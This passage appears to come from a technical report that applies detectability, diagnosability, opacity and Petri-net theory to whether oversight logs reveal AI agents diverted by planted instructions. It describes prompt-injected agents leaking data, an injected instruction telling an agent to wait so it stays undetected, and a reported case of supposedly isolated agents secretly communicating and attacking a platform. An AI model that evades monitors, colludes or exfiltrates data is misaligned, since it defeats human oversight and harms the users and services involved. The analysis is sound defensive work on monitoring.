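A model learned from past traces usually belongs in the last row. Merging states adds runs that nobody has observed, while filtering and limited data leave out runs the agent can make. So however well a learned model fits the traces, it can't be used to certify that a log is sufficient.

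The raw traces can still be evidence against a log. Suppose staged tests produce two runs with identical logs, and independent labels show that one agent is diverted after 500 entries and the other isn't. If both agents can keep running, no n below 500 works. A finite collection of traces can't prove that every n fails, but waiting 500 entries may be too long for the overseer.

I think a designer who wants to certify that a log is sufficient should build the model from the harness's code and then check it against traces. If the model can't reproduce a trace, it doesn't over-approximate the agent and needs correcting. The same check works during a live run. If a log entry is impossible from every state in the estimate, the estimate becomes empty, and the overseer knows that the model is wrong.

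Some omissions produce no such warning. In the first office table, a diverted agent can't edit. If a real diverted agent does edit, the estimate after "read, edit" is still {Drafting}, and the overseer is certain that the agent is on task when it isn't.

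## Questions that need less than the exact state

An overseer deciding whether to stop the office agent needs to know whether it is diverted, but not whether it is gathering papers or drafting a contract. Strong detectability requires the log to show both, so a log can fail just because it doesn't distinguish the two harmless tasks. Control theorists have defined several properties that require less. They may concern only some of the states, a past state, or a single hidden event, and probabilistic versions require only that the answer is very likely right.

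### Telling apart only the states that matter

Shu and Lin introduced D-detectability in 2011. The designer lists the pairs of states that the overseer must be able to tell apart, and any other pair can stay ambiguous forever. If T is the list, Balun and Masopust define a system as strongly D-detectable if

∃n ∀s ∀t: if |P(t)| > n, then (R(P(t)) × R(P(t))) ∩ T = ∅.

Once the log has more than n entries, the state estimate never contains both members of a pair listed in T. The weak and periodic versions likewise replace the single-state condition in the earlier definitions with the condition that the estimate contains no listed pair. Ordinary detectability is the special case in which T lists every pair of different states.

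Suppose state 0 of the two-state agent consists of two workflow stages, 0a (gathering) and 0b (drafting). The agent takes notes while gathering and rereads papers while drafting, so a read or an edit can leave it in either stage.

| State | read | edit | send outside | restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a (gathering) | goes to 0a, 0b or 1 | goes to 0a or 0b | cannot happen | goes to 0a |
| 0b (drafting) | goes to 0a, 0b or 1 | goes to 0a or 0b | cannot happen | goes to 0a |
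| 1 (diverted) | stays in 1 | stays in 1 | stays in 1 | goes to 0a |

The overseer only wants to tell "on task" from "following a planted instruction", so T contains (0a, 1) and (0b, 1) but not (0a, 0b). The original log still fails the strong test because it doesn't distinguish on-task agents from diverted ones. After one read the estimate is {0a, 0b, 1}, which contains both pairs in T, and it stays the same while the agent reads and edits.

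D-detectability does help with the improved log from earlier, which distinguishes reads that changed the agent's aim from reads that didn't. The possible estimates are {0a}, {0a, 0b} and {1}. An agent that edits forever keeps the estimate at {0a, 0b}, so the system still isn't strongly detectable. But no estimate contains a listed pair, so the system is strongly D-detectable with no delay.

Merging the two stages into one on-task state and running the ordinary test can discard useful information. In the first office model, the overseer could conclude from the log "read, send" that the agent was diverted, because an on-task agent always edits before it sends. If the designer merges Gathering and Drafting, the merged state allows reads and sends in any order, so the overseer can't tell from the same log whether the agent is on task or diverted. D-detectability keeps the detailed states in the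 calculation and relaxes only what the overseer has to conclude.

Yin describes two related properties. K-detectability allows the estimate to contain any states, up to K of them. This is a poor fit for agents, because K = 2 allows the estimate {on task, diverted} but rules out a set of three harmless workflow stages. Distinguishability uses a list of pairs, as D-detectability does, but doesn't allow the overseer an initial period of uncertainty, so it suits an agent that could do damage with its first few actions. The pair test can check distinguishability in polynomial time.

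### The cost of checking listed pairs

Relaxing the requirement can make it harder to check. Balun and Masopust compare the two kinds of detectability:

| Property | Exact state | Listed pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | NL-complete | NL-complete |
| Strong periodic | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Weak | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Weak periodic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

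Shu and Lin left open whether strong periodic D-detectability can be checked in polynomial time. Balun and Masopust proved that checking it is PSPACE-complete, so there is no polynomial-time test unless P = PSPACE. The problem stays PSPACE-complete with only two kinds of event, both observable. With a single observable event, there is still no polynomial-time test unless P = NP.

The difficulty is that the detector follows sets of two states instead of whole estimates. When the overseer needs the exact state, any set of two is a failure, so it doesn't matter which one the detector follows. With a list of pairs, some sets of two are harmless, and the detector can end up following a harmless set that is only part of an estimate that isn't harmless.

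Balun and Masopust illustrate this with a three-state system adapted from Shu and Lin. The observer doesn't know the initial state, and the only listed pair is (1, 3). One kind of entry leaves state 1 unchanged and swaps states 2 and 3. If that entry repeats forever, the estimate stays at {1, 2, 3}, which contains the listed pair, so the system fails. But the detector alternates between {1, 2} and {1, 3}. At every second entry it reaches {1, 2}, which doesn't contain the listed pair, so the system appears to pass.

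They also identify a class of models that are easy to check. In these models, the only cycles are self-loops, and a log entry that can leave the system in its current state can't also move it to another. Few agent models qualify. The two-state agent doesn't, because a read may or may not divert it.

The PSPACE result has limited practical importance for agents. A designer can get periodic certainty without any test by forcing restarts that always lead to one known state. A designer who wants to rely on ordinary log entries instead can test whether they provide periodic certainty by building the observer, if the model is small.

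### Settling a past state from later entries

An auditor reading last month's log can use entries from both before and after the moment in question. Delayed detectability, introduced earlier, uses both. In Yin's version, the parameter k₁ is the length of the initial period, and k₂ is the number of later entries the overseer may wait for.

A program calculates a delayed estimate by reading the log from both ends towards the chosen moment. The forward pass finds the states the agent could have been in given the earlier entries, and the backward pass finds the states from which the later entries were possible. Yin shows that the delayed estimate is exactly the set of states found by both passes.

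Zhang and Giua (2019), in *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems*, give the example of a system that alternates between the outputs a and b. After each b it is either ready to continue or has stopped for good, and the observer can't tell which. If another a arrives, the observer knows the system had been ready. The system isn't strongly detectable, but one later output is always enough to identify its earlier state. Zhang and Giua also give a polynomial-time test for this property that works without the two standard assumptions.

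If the system has stopped, it produces no more output, so an observer can't confirm from its output that it has stopped. The overseer of an agent that may have crashed has the same problem unless the harness records that the run has ended.

The earlier agent that sends something outside right after being diverted passes with k₂ = 1, because the log entry after each read shows whether that read diverted it. An auditor can therefore reconstruct the agent's state after every read.

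To prevent the leak as well, a harness could log each outgoing email before releasing it. In this example, the overseer's program could then read the "send outside" entry and block the email. If the overseer needs several later entries to decide, the harness would have to hold the email while the agent did other work, which isn't possible if the agent can't continue without a reply.

### How the run began

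Initial-state detectability requires that the overseer can determine which state the system started in after a bounded number of log entries. The problem of inferring the starting state is older than detectability, and Zhang traces it to Edward Moore's work on finite-state machines in the 1950s and Rudolf Kalman's work on linear differential equations in the 1960s.

For an agent, the initial state might be whether its memory already contained a planted note when the session began, or which of several hidden system prompts the provider was using. A program can keep a separate estimate for each possible initial state and discard any whose estimate becomes empty. Yin points out that once the overseer knows the initial state, later log entries can't make it uncertain again.

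Suppose an overseer joins the two-state agent midway and wants to know whether it was already diverted. The overseer can prove an earlier diversion from the log only if the agent sends something outside before its next read or restart. After a read, a later "send outside" could come from either an old diversion or a new one. After a restart, the agent is in state 0 whatever its state was before. The overseer can never prove from the log that the agent was on task when the overseer joined, because a diverted agent can also read, edit and restart.

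The restart shows that knowing the current state doesn't imply knowing the initial one. The converse also fails, because an overseer who watches from the beginning knows that the initial state is 0 but becomes uncertain of the current state after one read.

### Whether a hidden event has happened

Diagnosability is about events instead of states. *Recent Advances in Fault Diagnosis and Opacity Analysis in Discrete Event Systems* (Mangini, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system as diagnosable if an observer can always detect a fault from the observable outputs alone within a finite delay. Formally, for every run that ends in the fault, there is a number n such that, after n more events, every run with the same log also contains the fault.

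For the office agent, the fault could be "divert". The overseer would want to know whether the agent has ever followed a planted instruction, even if it no longer does. To track this, the designer makes two copies of each state, one for runs with no diversions and another for runs with at least one. If the estimate contains only copies of the second kind, the overseer knows that a diversion has happened.

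The two-state agent isn't diagnosable, because a diverted agent can keep reading and editing, and a restart removes the evidence without revealing that the agent was diverted.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that a deadline for detecting faults also lets the observer rule out past faults, even though the definition requires nothing on runs without a fault. If the observer learns of every fault within d steps, then on any fault-free run it always knows that there had been no fault up to d steps ago. The converse also holds. Bollig's observer can count every step, even one that shows nothing, so the result applies most directly to agents that log an entry at every step.

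Bollig also describes a system in which the observer eventually learns of every fault, but no single deadline covers all runs. After a fault, the system may look normal for any finite time, and then it must show a distinctive signal forever. An agent would be like this if, once diverted, it were certain to send something outside eventually, with no limit on when.

An ordinary finite automaton can't express the guarantee that a diverted agent will eventually do something that reveals the diversion. If the agent can repeat a cycle of innocent-looking actions a hundred times, it can repeat it forever. A designer who claims this guarantee is therefore adding an assumption to the model. Even if the assumption is true, it doesn't tell the overseer how long to wait.

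Detecting a fault after it happens may be too late, so Yin also covers prognosability, the ability to predict a fault beforehand. In each run, the observer must be able to justify an alarm before the run reaches a state where the fault could come next. The observer may raise an alarm only when the fault is certain to follow within a bounded number of steps. If the fault is "send outside", the two-state agent is not prognosable, because a diverted agent may never send anything. An overseer who wants to stop harmful emails would therefore have to accept some false alarms.

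### How opacity differs from a lack of detectability

Opacity keeps certain states secret from the observer. The designer chooses the secret states, and a system is current-state opaque if no log leads to an estimate that contains only secret states. A company might want its agent's log to be opaque so that outsiders who read it can't work out which client the agent is serving. An overseer would not want the log to be opaque about whether the agent is diverted.

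Zhang and Giua remark that opacity "can be seen as the absence of detectability", which is a useful first approximation. However, strong detectability fails if the observer can be uncertain about the state arbitrarily late on some runs, whereas opacity requires the observer to be uncertain about the secret on every run, whenever the system is in a secret state. Opacity also allows the observer to learn that the system is not in a secret state.

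A system can therefore have both properties, only one, or neither. "Diverted" is the secret state in these examples unless an example names another.

| | Strongly detectable | Not strongly detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | The agent starts in a secret state or an ordinary one. Its first entry is the same either way, and it then moves to a third, ordinary state for good. | The two-state agent, if on-task agents also send emails and the log omits recipients |
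| Not opaque | The two-state agent with the improved log | The two-state agent with the original log |

A system can fail even weak detectability without being opaque. Suppose an agent's log always shows whether it is diverted, but never which of two on-task stages or two diverted stages it is in. The estimate always contains two states, so the overseer never knows the exact state. But when both are diverted stages, the overseer learns the secret, that the agent is diverted.

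*Event Concealment and Concealability Enforcement in Discrete Event Systems Under Partial Observation* (Duan, Hadjicostis and Li, 2022) makes a similar comparison for hidden events. It calls a secret event concealable if every run that contains it has the same log as some run that doesn't. A system with a concealable event can't be diagnosable with respect to that event, but a system that isn't diagnosable may still reveal the event on some runs. The two-state agent reveals the event when it sends something outside. Showing that a log isn't opaque therefore gives an overseer little reassurance, because a single revealing run is enough to show it.

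A log that hides a state while the agent is in it can still reveal that state later. Suppose a diverted agent sends one email outside and then returns to its task, and an on-task agent never sends anything outside. The estimate is {0, 1} after a read and {0} after "send outside". A live overseer is never sure that the agent is currently diverted, so the diverted state is current-state opaque. But the email proves that the agent was diverted just before sending it, so an auditor reading the log afterward would find every such leak. A stricter form, infinite-step opacity, also rules out discovery in hindsight.

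Yin reports that checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, whereas diagnosability has a polynomial-time test. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* attributes the difficulty of checking opacity to a switch between "for all" and "there is", like the one that makes weak detectability hard to check.

### Likely answers

All the properties so far treat a state as either possible or impossible, but an overseer may accept a small enough chance of error. If the model includes a probability for each event, the overseer can calculate how likely each state in the estimate is.

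Shu and colleagues extended detectability to probabilistic systems. According to *Detectability in stochastic discrete event systems*, the earlier probabilistic definitions considered each log the system could produce. That paper defines A-detectability, which allows some logs to leave the state ambiguous if their total probability approaches zero as the log grows. Checking A-detectability is PSPACE-hard.

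AA-detectability, a later version from *Verification of detectability in Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2017), allows several states to remain possible forever, as long as the observer's certainty about one of them approaches 100%. This weaker property has a polynomial-time test.

In an invented example, the two-state agent reads one document, which has a 5% chance of diverting it with a planted instruction. A diverted agent sends something outside with probability 0.1 at each step, while an on-task agent only edits. After 20 steps, the agent has sent nothing outside.

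Imagine 10,000 agents in this situation. About 500 are diverted and 9,500 are not. As calculated earlier, about 12% of diverted agents send nothing in 20 steps, so about 61 of the 500 haven't sent anything. Neither have any of the 9,500. Of the 9,561 agents that have sent nothing, 61 are diverted, or about 0.6%. As a formula,

P(diverted | no send in 20 steps) = (0.05 × 0.9²⁰) / (0.05 × 0.9²⁰ + 0.95) ≈ 0.006.

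The chance that the agent is off-task keeps falling as it continues without sending. It drops below one in a thousand after 38 steps but never reaches zero. The estimate remains {0, 1} for the 95% of agents that are on-task, so this case isn't A-detectable. It is AA-detectable, because the overseer becomes either almost sure that the agent is on-task or completely sure that it isn't.

*Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* concerns S-diagnosability, a probabilistic version of diagnosability in which an observer can detect any failure within a bounded delay and with an arbitrarily small chance of error. In this example, a diverted agent has less than a 1% chance of going 44 steps without sending anything outside. An alarm triggered by "send outside" would therefore detect more than 99% of diversions within 44 steps, with no false alarms, but only after the agent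 had sent something.

The calculation holds only if the agent reads one risky document. If it reads another equally risky one after every ten steps, each read could divert it again. Even if the agent never sends anything, the probability that it has been diverted settles into a cycle, from about 8% just after a read to about 3% just before the next, so the overseer does not become more certain in the long run.

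It also assumes that on-task agents never email strangers. If they do so legitimately at 1% of steps, twenty quiet steps still lower the chance of diversion from 5% to about 0.8%. But a "send outside" entry immediately after the read no longer proves that the agent is diverted, and raises the chance only from 5% to about 34%.

### An agent that waits

The most serious weakness is the figure of 0.1 per step for the chance that a diverted agent sends an email. A designer might estimate it by staging attacks and measuring how soon diverted agents send one, but an attacker who suspects monitoring can add a line to the planted text telling the agent to do nothing unusual for the first 50 steps. A diverted agent then behaves exactly like an on-task one for all 20 steps, so the overseer learns nothing from the lack of an email and the chance of diversion is still 5%.

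The overseer usually won't know whether the instruction includes a delay. The table gives the chance that the agent is diverted, given that it has sent nothing outside for a certain number of steps, under three assumptions about what diverted agents do.

| Steps without a send | All send with probability 0.1 per step | One in five waits, the rest send as before | All wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
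| 10 | 1.8% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 40 | 0.08% | 1.1% | 5% |

If one diverted agent in five waits for longer than the overseer watches, the chance never falls below about 1%, however many quiet steps go by. After 40 steps, an overseer who assumed that no diverted agents wait would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 14. The overseer can't discover this mistake from the log, because the log is the same in all three columns until an agent sends something.

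A diverted agent that is still collecting files affects the calculation in the same way as one that is hiding. The strict estimate is {0, 1} throughout the table. It is less informative than a percentage, but it remains correct when the agent waits, because the model includes no assumption that a diverted agent will act soon.

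## Several agents acting at once

The agents in the examples so far worked alone, but many now work in groups. According to *CoAgent* (2026), Claude Code runs teams of sub-agents in parallel, and Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. Their overseer has to infer every agent's state, and each agent can change the files that the others read.

### Entries that name no agent

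Suppose two copies of the two-state agent, A and B, work at the same time. The harness writes their entries to one log without recording which agent acted. Two digits give the state of the pair, so 10 means A is diverted and B is on task. Both start on task, in state 00.

The first entry is "read". Either agent may have made it, and the document may have diverted that agent, so the estimate is {00, 10, 01}. The second entry is "send outside", which only a diverted agent can do. That leaves {10, 01}. The overseer knows that exactly one agent is following a planted instruction, but not which one.

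The table continues the log with a restart. In the last column, each entry also names the agent, which here is always A.

| Entry | Estimate without names | Agents on task, agents diverted | Estimate with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | {00} | 2, 0 | {00} |
| read | {00, 10, 01} | 2, 0 or 1, 1 | {00, 10} |
| send outside | {10, 01} | 1, 1 | {10} |
| restart | {00, 10, 01} | 2, 0 or 1, 1 | {00} |

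The third column gives only the number of agents in each state. In the theory of Petri nets, introduced below, this count is called the marking. After "send outside", the overseer knows the marking exactly, even though the pair could still be in either of two states.

The marking is enough for an overseer who would respond by stopping both agents, but not for one who wants to restart only the diverted agent or find out which client's folder leaked. In a group of a hundred, stopping every agent would interrupt 99 that were doing their jobs.

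The overseer can also lose track of how many agents are diverted. If the log had contained two reads before the send, each agent might have made one of them, so both could be diverted. The unnamed restart in the table has a similar effect, because the harness may have restarted the wrong agent.

Counting the agents in each state makes the model much smaller. A hundred two-state agents have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) joint states but only 101 possible counts.

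Agent names also help the overseer notice a faulty model. Suppose A reads a document and B, which has read nothing, sends something outside. The model doesn't allow this, so the named log leaves no possible states in the estimate, and the overseer learns that B picked up the instruction some other way, perhaps from A. Without names, the log is just "read, send outside", which looks like an ordinary diversion. This check requires each name to belong to a single agent, so the ambiguity returns if the harness logs sub-agents under their parent's name.

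Even with names, a pair of agents can fail the strong test when each would pass it alone. Suppose an agent's first entry leaves two states possible, and its second entry determines its state from then on. Alone, it is strongly detectable with n = 1. In a pair of such agents, A can make one entry and then wait while B makes any number of entries, and A's state remains ambiguous throughout. The definition counts entries in the whole log, so no n is large enough. A harness that gives every agent a turn within a fixed number of entries removes this problem.

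### Logs with no common order

Agents on different machines often write separate logs, and their clocks may not match. If agents A and B each log ten entries, there are 184,756 ways to interleave the two logs, because each interleaving is a choice of which 10 of the 20 positions hold A's entries. A third log of ten entries raises the number to about 5.6 trillion.

An agent's state can depend on the order in which the agents acted. Suppose the overseer knows that B was diverted when it wrote to a shared notes file, and that A has read nothing else that could contain a planted instruction. If A read the file before B wrote to it, A is on task, but if A read it afterwards, A may be diverted. If the read and the write are each the fifth entry in their logs, half of the interleavings (92,378) put the read first. Without more information, the overseer has to allow for both orders, so its estimate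 of A's state is {0, 1}.

An overseer's program can avoid going through every interleaving by keeping one estimate for each pair of positions, such as "four entries into A's log and seven into B's". It computes each estimate from those one entry earlier in either log. Two logs of ten entries have 11 × 11 = 121 such pairs. This makes the computation easy, but it can't recover the order of the entries if nobody recorded it.

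The order of most actions doesn't matter. If agent A edits one draft while agent B edits another, it makes no difference who went first. When A reads the notes and B writes to them, the overseer only needs the order of that read and that write, which version numbers would supply. If the log shows that A read version 3 and B wrote version 4, then A read first, regardless of the timestamps.

### Stale reads and other concurrency faults

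A log in perfect order can still mislead someone who looks only at the latest version of each file. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that reads a file called utils.py and starts writing a program that calls one of its functions. Before it finishes, a second agent renames the function. The first agent then saves a program that calls a function that no longer exists, even though both agents did their own tasks correctly.

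This mistake, called a stale read, is an old problem in databases. Yang and colleagues argue that language models make it worse, because an agent may reason for seconds or minutes between reading and acting, while a tool call takes milliseconds. They distinguish environment state, which any agent can change, from agent-local state, such as a context window, which only its owner can change directly. Someone overseeing a group of agents therefore needs to know both what a file contains now and which version each agent last read.

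Tracking whether each agent's copy of each shared file is current adds many states to the model. With three agents and four shared files, there are twelve such facts, each true or false, and so up to 4,096 combinations. If the log contains every read and write with its version number, the overseer can work out all twelve. If it contains only writes, the overseer's estimate may have to include many of the combinations.

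*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) defines four faults precisely enough for a program to look for them. The definitions also determine what a log must contain for a program to find each fault.

| Fault | What happens | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent acts on a value that another agent changed while it was generating | Values read and written, with the times of both |
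| Phantom tool | An agent calls a tool that disappeared after the agent chose it | The tools available at the choice and at the call |
| Causal cascade | An action stands although the system has undone an earlier action it relied on | Which actions each one relied on, and which the system undid |
| Tool-effect reordering | Effects occur in a different order from the one the agent intended | The intended order and the actual order |

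Formally, one agent's operation i is a stale generation if another agent's operation j writes something that i has read, and

read time of i < write time of j < write time of i,

and the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote. Khan gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. The user moves the trip to 21 June while it is still drafting, and the agent books the 14th.

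Khan points out that a flat history without the last two fields can't establish whether a causal cascade happened, so such a log is insufficient. A program can still flag every read of a value that no surviving logged action wrote. This catches the cascades but also flags harmless reads of values that were there from the start. Logging those initial values as writes removes these false alarms.

Nobody has good figures for how often the faults occur in practice. Khan ran 300 sessions with GPT-4o and found stale generation in 1%, 35% or 100% of them, depending on the type of task, but designed the 1% and 100% tasks to produce such results. Khan also reproduced a lost update, in which one agent's change silently overwrites another's, in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, and found effects occurring in the wrong order in the LangGraph framework.

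Yang and colleagues think that concurrency explains many failures that others attribute to poor coordination. In one system they cite, a group of agents scored 63.3% when each had a separate working copy and 55.5% when they shared one, while a single agent scored 57.2%. This is good evidence that isolation helped that system. Their broader claim that stale reads and inconsistent state caused failures other researchers labelled "inter-agent misalignment" is more doubtful. Khan treats such misalignment as a different kind of failure.

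A stale read may also be harmless. *CoAgent* gives the example of an agent that scans a log file before another agent adds a line to it, which changes nothing the first agent relies on. Khan found that the share of mismatches that changed an agent's decision ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the agent's role. Version numbers can therefore show that an agent's information is out of date, but not whether the agent would have acted differently with the current version.

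Reads are harder to record than writes because they leave the shared files unchanged. *S-Bus* (2026) describes software that sits between the agents and their shared data and reconstructs what each agent has read. The agents' own reports are less reliable. The paper gives an over-claiming rate of 32% when a language model judged the reports and 49% when a person did. The software's guarantees cover only the reads it can observe.

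### A fixed group of agents

If the number of agents is fixed, a designer can write one small automaton for each agent and combine them. A private event changes only the state of the agent it belongs to, while an event shared by two agents, such as a message from one to the other, changes the states of both at once. Private events have different names for different agents, so this framework assumes that log entries identify who acted.

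The combined automaton quickly becomes too large to build. Ten agents with 12 states each have about 62 billion joint states, and the pair test would involve up to 3.8 × 10²¹ pairs.

*Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* shows that checking strong detectability for such groups from their separate automata is PSPACE-complete, and so is checking its periodic version. Yin and Lafortune had already shown that the strong problem is PSPACE-hard. The paper adds a search that needs only polynomial memory, because it stores two joint states at a time instead of building the combined automaton. For ten agents, each joint state is a list of ten entries.

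If the number of agents is bounded by a constant, checking strong detectability is NL-complete, as it is for a single agent. This result is of limited help because the number of joint states still grows exponentially with that constant.

Checking weak detectability for a group of agents is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory exponential in the size of the input. Provably, no method that uses only polynomial memory can check it for every group.

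The proof builds a binary counter from n automata with six states each. Each automaton acts as one digit, so together they can count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, and thirty of them can count past a billion. The proof uses such counters to turn weak detectability into the question of whether a program with exponentially large memory accepts its input. A log that reveals the group's state exists only if the program accepts, and that log records the program's whole computation.

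Weak detectability becomes easier to check if every shared event leaves a log entry. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, because the overseer can keep a separate estimate of each agent's state and combine the estimates without losing information. For ten agents with 12 states each, the separate estimates take 120 yes-or-no values, while a single estimate for the whole group could take 62 billion.

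Estimating each agent's state separately loses information when unlogged interactions link those states. Suppose A and B had an unlogged exchange in which either both accepted a planted instruction or neither did. If 1 means an agent accepted the instruction and 0 means it didn't, the joint estimate is {00, 11}. Separate estimates of {0, 1} for each agent would also allow 01 and 10. If A then sends something outside, revealing that it accepted the instruction, the overseer can infer from the joint estimate that B did too, but can't infer this from the separate estimates.

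The same shortcut applies to live tracking, so a designer who can't log everything should give priority to the events through which agents affect each other. Log entries also have to distinguish the events that matter. If an entry records that A sent B a message but omits the text, the overseer may not know whether the message contained a planted instruction, and the agents' states are linked again.

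### When the agents are not isolated

All of this assumes that the designer knows which events the agents share. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes a case in which that assumption was wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

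A designer who trusted the isolation would have modelled each agent separately, with no event through which one could influence another. Such a model omits runs that the real agents made, so passing the strong test guarantees nothing. An overseer using the model to track each agent might have ruled out states that the agent could reach only by hearing from the others.

Adding the missing events afterwards may not make the log sufficient. METR had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but its data still lacked a small fraction of the communication and activity. Suppose a cautious designer assumes that any agent could receive an unlogged message at any moment, and that the message could divert it from its task. In the two-state model, no log entry could then show that an agent is still on task. The log can be sufficient only if something other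 than the log limits how the agents communicate.

### Agents that start other agents

Some agents can start new agents while they work. If there is no limit on how many they start, the system can have infinitely many joint states, and neither building the observer nor running the pair test is guaranteed to finish. A labelled Petri net can describe such a system with a finite diagram.

A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. For agents, a place can stand for a state, with one token for each agent in it. The marking M gives the number of tokens M(p) in every place p. A transition t can occur if each place p has at least the Pre(p,t) tokens that t removes from it. If t adds Post(p,t) tokens, the new marking is

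M′(p) = M(p) − Pre(p,t) + Post(p,t).

In a labelled net, a transition's label is its log entry. Transitions that leave no entry have no label, and different transitions can have the same label.

The net below is an invented example with two places, "on task" and "diverted". A new agent starts with a copy of its parent's context, so any agent started by a diverted agent is also diverted.

| Transition | Removes | Adds | Log entry |
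|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless read | 1 on task | 1 on task | read |
| Diverting read | 1 on task | 1 diverted | read |
| On-task agent starts another | 1 on task | 2 on task | spawn |
| Diverted agent starts another | 1 diverted | 2 diverted | spawn |
| Diverted agent sends a file | 1 diverted | 1 diverted | send outside |

Let (1, 0) mean one agent on task and none diverted. From this marking, the log "spawn, read, send outside" leaves (1, 1) as the only possible marking. Either agent could have produced the next "spawn", so the estimate becomes {(2, 1), (1, 2)}. After ten such entries there are twelve agents, of which one to eleven may be diverted, so the estimate contains eleven markings. Each further "spawn" adds one more.

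### Testing strong detectability with a twin net

In *Deciding Detectability for Labeled Petri Nets*, Masopust and Yin (2018) worked out which forms of detectability a program can check in such nets. They kept the two standard assumptions about halting and unobservable loops, and also assumed that the initial marking is known.

For strong detectability they extend the pair test. Two copies of the net run on the same log, just as the two copies of an automaton did, and together they form the twin net. The original net fails the strong test exactly when the twin net has a run

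M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → M₃

that meets three conditions:

1. The part from M₁ to M₂ contains at least one transition.
2. M₁ ≤ M₂, meaning that no place has fewer tokens at M₂ than at M₁.
3. At M₃, some place holds different numbers of tokens in the two copies.

A run of a finite automaton must return to the same pair of states to form a cycle. An unbounded net can repeat a sequence of transitions without returning to an earlier marking, because extra tokens never stop a transition from occurring. The copies can therefore repeat from M₂ whatever they did between M₁ and M₂, any number of times, and so delay the point at which they differ past any n. Repeating these steps may change the difference between the copies, but at most one number of repetitions can cancel it.

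The converse uses Dickson's lemma (1913), which implies that any infinite sequence of markings contains a marking at least as large in every place as an earlier one. So if the copies can differ arbitrarily late, some run must contain a stretch that meets the first two conditions.

The example net fails after two steps. Both copies start at (1, 0), and in each copy an on-task agent starts another, which brings both to (2, 0). Both copies then log "read", but an agent is diverted in only one of them, so that copy is at (1, 1) while the other is still at (2, 0).

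This test depends on a limitation of Petri nets, which can't make a transition wait until a place is empty. They therefore can't express a rule such as "send the summary once no agents are running." A designer can leave the waiting condition out of the model. The net then allows every run the agents can make, plus some they can't, so if the net passes the test, the real agents do too.

### The cost of the strong test

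Masopust and Yin showed that a program can always determine whether the twin net has such a run. They wrote the conditions in Yen's path logic, a language for statements about runs of Petri nets. Other researchers had reduced questions in this logic to the reachability problem, the problem of deciding whether a net can reach an exact marking. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that a program can always solve that problem. Zhang and Giua later extended Masopust and Yin's result to nets that can halt, which matters for agents because most eventually finish.

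Strong detectability can be checked by an algorithm, but doing so can be impractical. Masopust and Yin proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory exponential in the input size. They did this by reducing the coverability problem to it. Coverability asks whether a net can reach a marking with at least a given number of tokens in each place, such as whether five diverted agents and a valid administrator password can ever exist at the same time.

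The construction gives every existing transition its own label and adds two unlabeled transitions. Both new transitions need the tokens in the coverability question's target marking, and each puts a token in a different new place. A separate loop keeps the net running. If the net can cover the target marking, either new transition may occur without a log entry, and the overseer can never find out which new place has the token. If it can't, only transitions with their own labels occur, so the overseer always knows the marking.

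The target is therefore coverable exactly when the modified net is not strongly detectable. The preprint's proof states this equivalence the wrong way round. The slip doesn't affect the theorem, because a program that answers a yes-or-no question in exponential memory can answer the opposite question with the same amount of memory.

Masopust and Yin also gave a conditional upper limit, but its condition is false. They showed that strong detectability would be EXPSPACE-complete if reachability were in EXPSPACE, as some had conjectured. Czerwiński and Orlikowski (2021), in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete*, and Leroux (2021), in *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive*, independently proved that reachability is vastly harder. By Leroux's account, a weaker result from 2019 had already refuted the conjecture by putting reachability beyond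 any fixed number of stacked exponentials.

The new bound involves the Ackermann function, whose first three values in Czerwiński and Orlikowski's version are 2, 4 and 16. The fourth is a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. The 2021 proofs remove the argument for an exponential upper bound on strong detectability, leaving a lower bound of exponential memory and, through the reduction to reachability, an Ackermann upper bound. They don't show that strong detectability is as hard as reachability, since a problem can be easier than the one it reduces to.

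These are worst cases, and people use reachability tools on real systems. *Deciding Serializability in Network Systems* (2026) lists several of these tools and builds on one called SMPT. A designer with a small net may get an answer quickly, but has no useful guarantee of how long it will take.

### Why no program can check the weak property

Masopust and Yin proved that no program can correctly determine, for every labelled Petri net, whether the net is weakly detectable. They used language inclusion, the problem of determining whether one net can leave every log that another net can. Michel Hack had shown in 1976 that this problem is undecidable.

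Given two nets, G₁ and G₂, they build one larger net that works roughly as follows:

1. Its first entry is always the same. Without revealing its choice, it then imitates either G₁ or one of two identical copies of G₂.
2. At some point, it may stop imitating and make a second standard entry.
3. If it was imitating G₁, it can then remove the leftover tokens one at a time, with an entry for each. Afterwards it stays in a single final marking and repeats another entry forever.
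4. If it was imitating a copy of G₂, it can leave the same kinds of entries, but the overseer never finds out which copy it used.

If G₁ can produce some log that G₂ can't, the larger net can produce that log and then empty its places. Only one marking is then possible, so the larger net is weakly detectable. If G₂ can produce every log that G₁ can, any log could have come from either copy of G₂, so at least two markings always remain possible. A program that could check weak detectability could therefore also decide language inclusion, which no program can do.

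The third step is there because G₁ might have several possible markings after the same log. Removing enough tokens reduces them all to the empty marking.

Individual nets can still be easy to check for detectability. The example net is weakly detectable because an on-task agent and its copies can keep starting new agents forever without reading anything. If they do, the overseer always knows that none of them is diverted. As with a single agent, weak detectability is no reason to trust the log.

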